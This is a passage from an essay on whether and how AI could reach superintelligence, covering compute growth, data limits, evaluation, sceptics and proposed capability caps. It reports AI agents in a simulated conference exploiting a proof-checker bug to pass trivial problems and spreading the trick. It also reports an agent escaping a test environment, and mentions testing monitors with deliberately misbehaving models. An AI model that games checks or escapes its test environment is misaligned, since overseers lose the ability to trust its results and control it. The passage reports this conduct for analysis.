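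Spending is the least sustainable of the three. Growing 2.5 times a year for ten years multiplies it by about 9,500, so a company that now spends $10 billion a year on hardware would then spend $95 trillion a year, most of what the world economy produces today. If spending grew for four more years and then levelled off, the ten-year total would be nearer 100 million than ten billion. But Ho and colleagues, who built the scale that joins benchmarks together, estimate that algorithms improve sixfold each year instead of threefold, which would double the yearly rate.

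Genewein and colleagues then suppose that models stop getting smarter at the human level, while effective compute keeps growing. If the first such system is so expensive that its owners can run only 1,000 copies, they could run 10,000 a year later. After five years they could run 100 million, or a million that are each a hundred times faster. After ten years they could run ten trillion, more than a thousand for every person alive. This assumes that running a model gets cheaper as quickly as training one does, which may not be true.

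### Why numbers and speed aren't enough

How much the copies would achieve depends on the problem. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a certain proof, about 100 out of 100 million copies should succeed, and a proof checker would identify the correct proofs. If the problem is to find the best strategy for a company, there may be 100 good answers among nearly 100 million bad ones, with no reliable way to tell which are good. If the solution needs an idea that no copy can have, no number of copies will find it.

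Extra speed helps when each step depends on the one before, but it shortens only the thinking. A project that takes eight years of thought and two years of experiments would still take a little over two years if the thinking became a hundred times faster.

The study points out, though, that the line between quantity and quality is blurred. Chess programs play better moves when they have longer to search, so making them faster also makes them better players. Today's language models also improve with more thinking time, but they plateau fairly soon.

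Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of fast, human-level systems would amount to superintelligence. They may be right under their own definition, which requires outperforming a large group of experts, since a much larger group of equally clever machines might do that. But no machine in that group would need to have a thought that a person couldn't. Although the study's definition of superintelligence is demanding, it is therefore easier to meet by adding machines than Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence.

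### Four routes

One route from human level to superintelligence is to keep scaling up models, data and computing power. According to the study, this probably would not work on its own, because brute-force search fails even in chess. Strong chess programs succeed by selecting the few moves worth examining, and improving that selection has usually required better methods.

New methods are therefore another route to superintelligence. Some would extend current designs, for instance by letting a model keep learning after its release. Others would replace those designs, and Genewein and colleagues consider such methods nearly impossible to forecast.

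AI systems could also work in groups. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so large companies need layers of managers, but an AI chief executive could talk to all of them at once. However, human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and it is unclear how much copies of one model would share this benefit. In the networks trained on chess players' games, pooling many players' moves removed their random slips but not the mistakes they shared, and a group of copies could have the same problem.

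The remaining route is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The study compares three forms of it to human evolution:

- Systems can improve their own code and chips, as genetic evolution improved brains.
- They can produce proofs, tools and training data for their successors, as people pass on textbooks. AlphaZero improved in this way by learning from its own games.
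- They can specialise, which frees resources for further specialisation. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how long each round takes. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, ten doublings take just under two years, and in theory infinitely many take exactly two. If every doubling takes a year, ten take ten years. If each takes 20% longer than the last, ten take about 26 years. A small difference between how fast AI speeds up research and how fast research gets harder therefore has very large effects, and that difference is hard to measure in the early rounds.

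### What could get in the way

| Possible bottleneck | Why it might slow progress | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers use up the good human text | Models can produce data through practice, simulation and longer thinking |
| Money, energy and chips | Every further step in scale costs more | AI may earn enough to pay for it, or learn to need less |
| Current designs | Text prediction with later training may stop improving | Researchers keep adding parts, such as tools and better memory |
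| Harder research | Each advance takes more work than the last | Owners can quickly add more AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems may be unable to form new concepts | Large groups might still go beyond people |
| Evaluation | People can't reliably mark work better than their own | Systems could set and mark tests automatically |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments may limit development after accidents or protests | Countries and companies compete with each other |

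As evidence that research gets harder, the study cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could have 18 times as many AI researchers in about 15 months, or in about two years if its spending stayed flat. These AI researchers would still need computing power for their experiments and would have to wait for the results.

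Genewein and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that AI will probably either stall below the human level or pass through it fairly smoothly. It would stop exactly there only if it hit several of these bottlenecks at once and each was a hard limit. This argument is persuasive if the human level is an arbitrary point on the scale. But people write the training text and mark the answers, so shortages of data and of reliable marking could well appear at about our level.

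### Running out of text

Epoch AI's Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text was around 300 trillion tokens. Llama 3, released that year, was trained on about 15 trillion. The computing power used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so the data should double each year. At that pace, training data would grow from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in a little over four years, reaching the full stock in 2028. Villalobos's team likewise expects high-quality text to run out later this decade.

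Companies could train models on text written by other models, but this can make each generation worse than the last. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents. If a model writes a thousand new documents and includes the fact at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A successor trained only on those documents then can't learn the fact. Over several generations, rare knowledge disappears and errors build up.

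Genewein and colleagues reply that model-written data can be better than what the model would normally produce. A system can think for a long time, keep only its best answers and train its successor to reach them quickly. It can also learn by acting in simulations or in the world, and more computing power allows more of this experience. Companies have already moved in this direction. According to the study, over the past year they have begun to use as much computing power for training after the text-prediction stage as for text prediction itself, and even more.

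The reply works best where something other than a person can sort good answers from bad ones, as a proof checker did for AlphaProof. Elsewhere, a model that selects its own best answers is limited by its own judgement. Running out of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics, but it could slow progress in subjects where nobody can check an answer quickly.

### Marking work that is better than ours

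The evaluation problem affects training and measurement. A model can't learn from a reward that doesn't distinguish a good answer from a better one, and researchers can't tell whether a new method is an improvement if every test is either too easy or impossible to mark. Strong systems also find the flaws in automatic marking.

The study describes an experiment by Davide Paglieri and colleagues (2026), who asked AI agents to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, who used it on more unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri's team thinks the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.

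This happened in mathematics, where checking is easiest. Several independent checkers checked the Riemann proof for this reason, but few subjects have even one checker.

One of two ways Genewein and colleagues propose to get around the problem is to let AI systems set tests for each other, or compete directly, as chess programs do. The system setting a test doesn't have to be more capable than the one taking it, since some questions, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number, are much easier to set and mark than to answer. But such puzzles measure particular skills, and the researchers concede that nobody knows how to build a practical test of general ability above the human level.

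The other way is to judge systems by an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress. This is much closer to what people care about, but training could be slow because a useful result may take years. Evaluation therefore looks like the most serious of the seven bottlenecks to broad superhuman ability. It could leave systems far ahead of us in subjects where answers can be checked, and only a little ahead, or ahead by an unknown amount, in the rest.

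### How much room there is above us

The task limits how far even a perfect mind can outperform people. In noughts and crosses, anyone who learns a few rules can force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child who knows them.

Chess has much more headroom. Under the Elo rating system, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and lists of chess programs put the best a little above 3,600, a gap of about 750 points. The formula then gives Carlsen 1/76, or about 1.3%, which is two or three draws in a hundred games. Since novices have ratings of around 800, the programs are further above the champion by more than a third of the distance between novice and champion.

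These figures are only a rough guide, because programs get their ratings by playing other programs and people get theirs by playing people. The two groups have played few games against each other, so their ratings can't be compared accurately. Handicap games avoid this problem, and a version of the program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games that it started without one of its knights.

Weather forecasting has less room for improvement because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors later. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only 20 days. In reality the smallest errors grow faster, and meteorologists expect detailed daily forecasts to fail beyond about two weeks. Current forecasts are already useful for more than a week. A superintelligence could improve the instruments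 and the calculations, but it couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

Genewein and colleagues list several limits, including the speed of light, the energy that computation needs, the time that experiments take, and questions that no program can answer. They admit that such limits rarely determine what a superintelligence could do, because a good approximation is often enough. For example, no computer could search enough positions to play perfect chess, but a program can beat Magnus Carlsen without playing perfectly.

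Mathematics occasionally shows exactly how much room for improvement is left. People had reduced the exponent for multiplying tables of numbers to about 2.37 before OpenAI proved that the best possible value is 9/4, a limit that applies to any intelligence. But supposed limits can turn out to be wrong. The study cites an October 2026 preprint by Claude that gives a method for solving 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, in time that grows more slowly than any exponential. Many computer scientists had assumed that no such method existed.

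Narayanan and Kapoor expect that most real tasks leave little room to outperform humans, and they are probably right about predicting distant events. Their case is weaker for design, because an engineer can search a huge number of possible drugs or machines and needs only one that works, whereas a forecaster has to be right about one future. Nobody knows how good the best designs are, so we can't conclude that human experts are near the limit just because they have stopped improving.

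### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky has long argued that the least and most gifted people are close together on any scale of intelligence that also includes mice. If so, AI should take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then cross the whole range almost at once. The research group AI Impacts checked this against past progress in AI. Chess programs took about half a century to get from beginner's level to beating the world champion, and Go programs took around 30 years. But on ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in photographs, programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

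Measured by how long researchers needed to cross it, the human range is therefore wide in some tasks. Those times also depend on money and effort, which have increased enormously. In mathematics, language models went from failing most school contest problems in 2021 to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In none of these games or subjects has progress stopped at the level of the best person. This is good evidence that the human level isn't a natural barrier, but it comes from tasks with clear results, which the evaluation problem affects least.

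### Two sceptics

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but denies that this will lead to runaway progress. He calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A cruder model than his illustrates what that could mean. Suppose one unit of progress leads to r further units, which lead to r² more, and so on. The loop sustains itself when r reaches 1. If it must be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and each unit of outside progress grows to only 1.11 to 1.25 units in total.

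Naam bases this on diminishing returns. Keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to maintain it. He also sees no sign of acceleration. METR's time horizons have doubled faster in recent years, which seems to show some acceleration, but higher spending could be the cause, and Naam doubts that METR's tasks reflect real work. The larger uncertainty is whether r will stay low as models improve at research. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

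His argument is mainly about speed. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and steady improvement could eventually take it far past humans. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about runaway improvement but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, that many key innovations are missing, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He considers recursive improvement an old science-fiction idea that lets people avoid the technical details.

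DeepMind's researchers partly agree with Newport. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods fall short even of human-level general intelligence, and they name some missing parts, including continual learning and reliable planning. The disagreement is about how hard those parts will be to find. Newport doesn't explain why finding them should take very long, and the age of an idea is not evidence against it. He also points out that many of the best AI systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with language models. That is a good reason not to equate AI with chatbots, but it also suggests the field has other ways forward if language models stall.

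### Calls for a limit

Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference held in Berkeley in October, said developers may need to limit how intelligent future systems become. He adds that the idea makes sense only if current designs can lead to superintelligence, and that much depends on how people define and measure it.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the same proposal publicly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough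 safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first threshold should be or who would enforce it.

The proposal is evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expect. They know about models the public hasn't seen, but they also have commercial reasons to describe their products as nearly superhuman. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that an agent's escape from a test environment led it to stop training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, at a cost to its competitive position. That suggests the concern is more than advertising, but it doesn't show how far the technology can exceed human abilities.

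OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which researchers also used to compare GPT-3 with human guessers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one good measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is better than counting computing power alone but may not be exactly right for setting limits.

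Perplexity would be a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people, because even small, weak models passed the human score years ago. It also describes the base model and doesn't capture what later training adds, such as the mathematical skill DeepSeek's model gained from reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable.

OpenAI would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. This avoids measuring superhuman intelligence directly. Researchers can test the monitoring by having a model misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitors notice.
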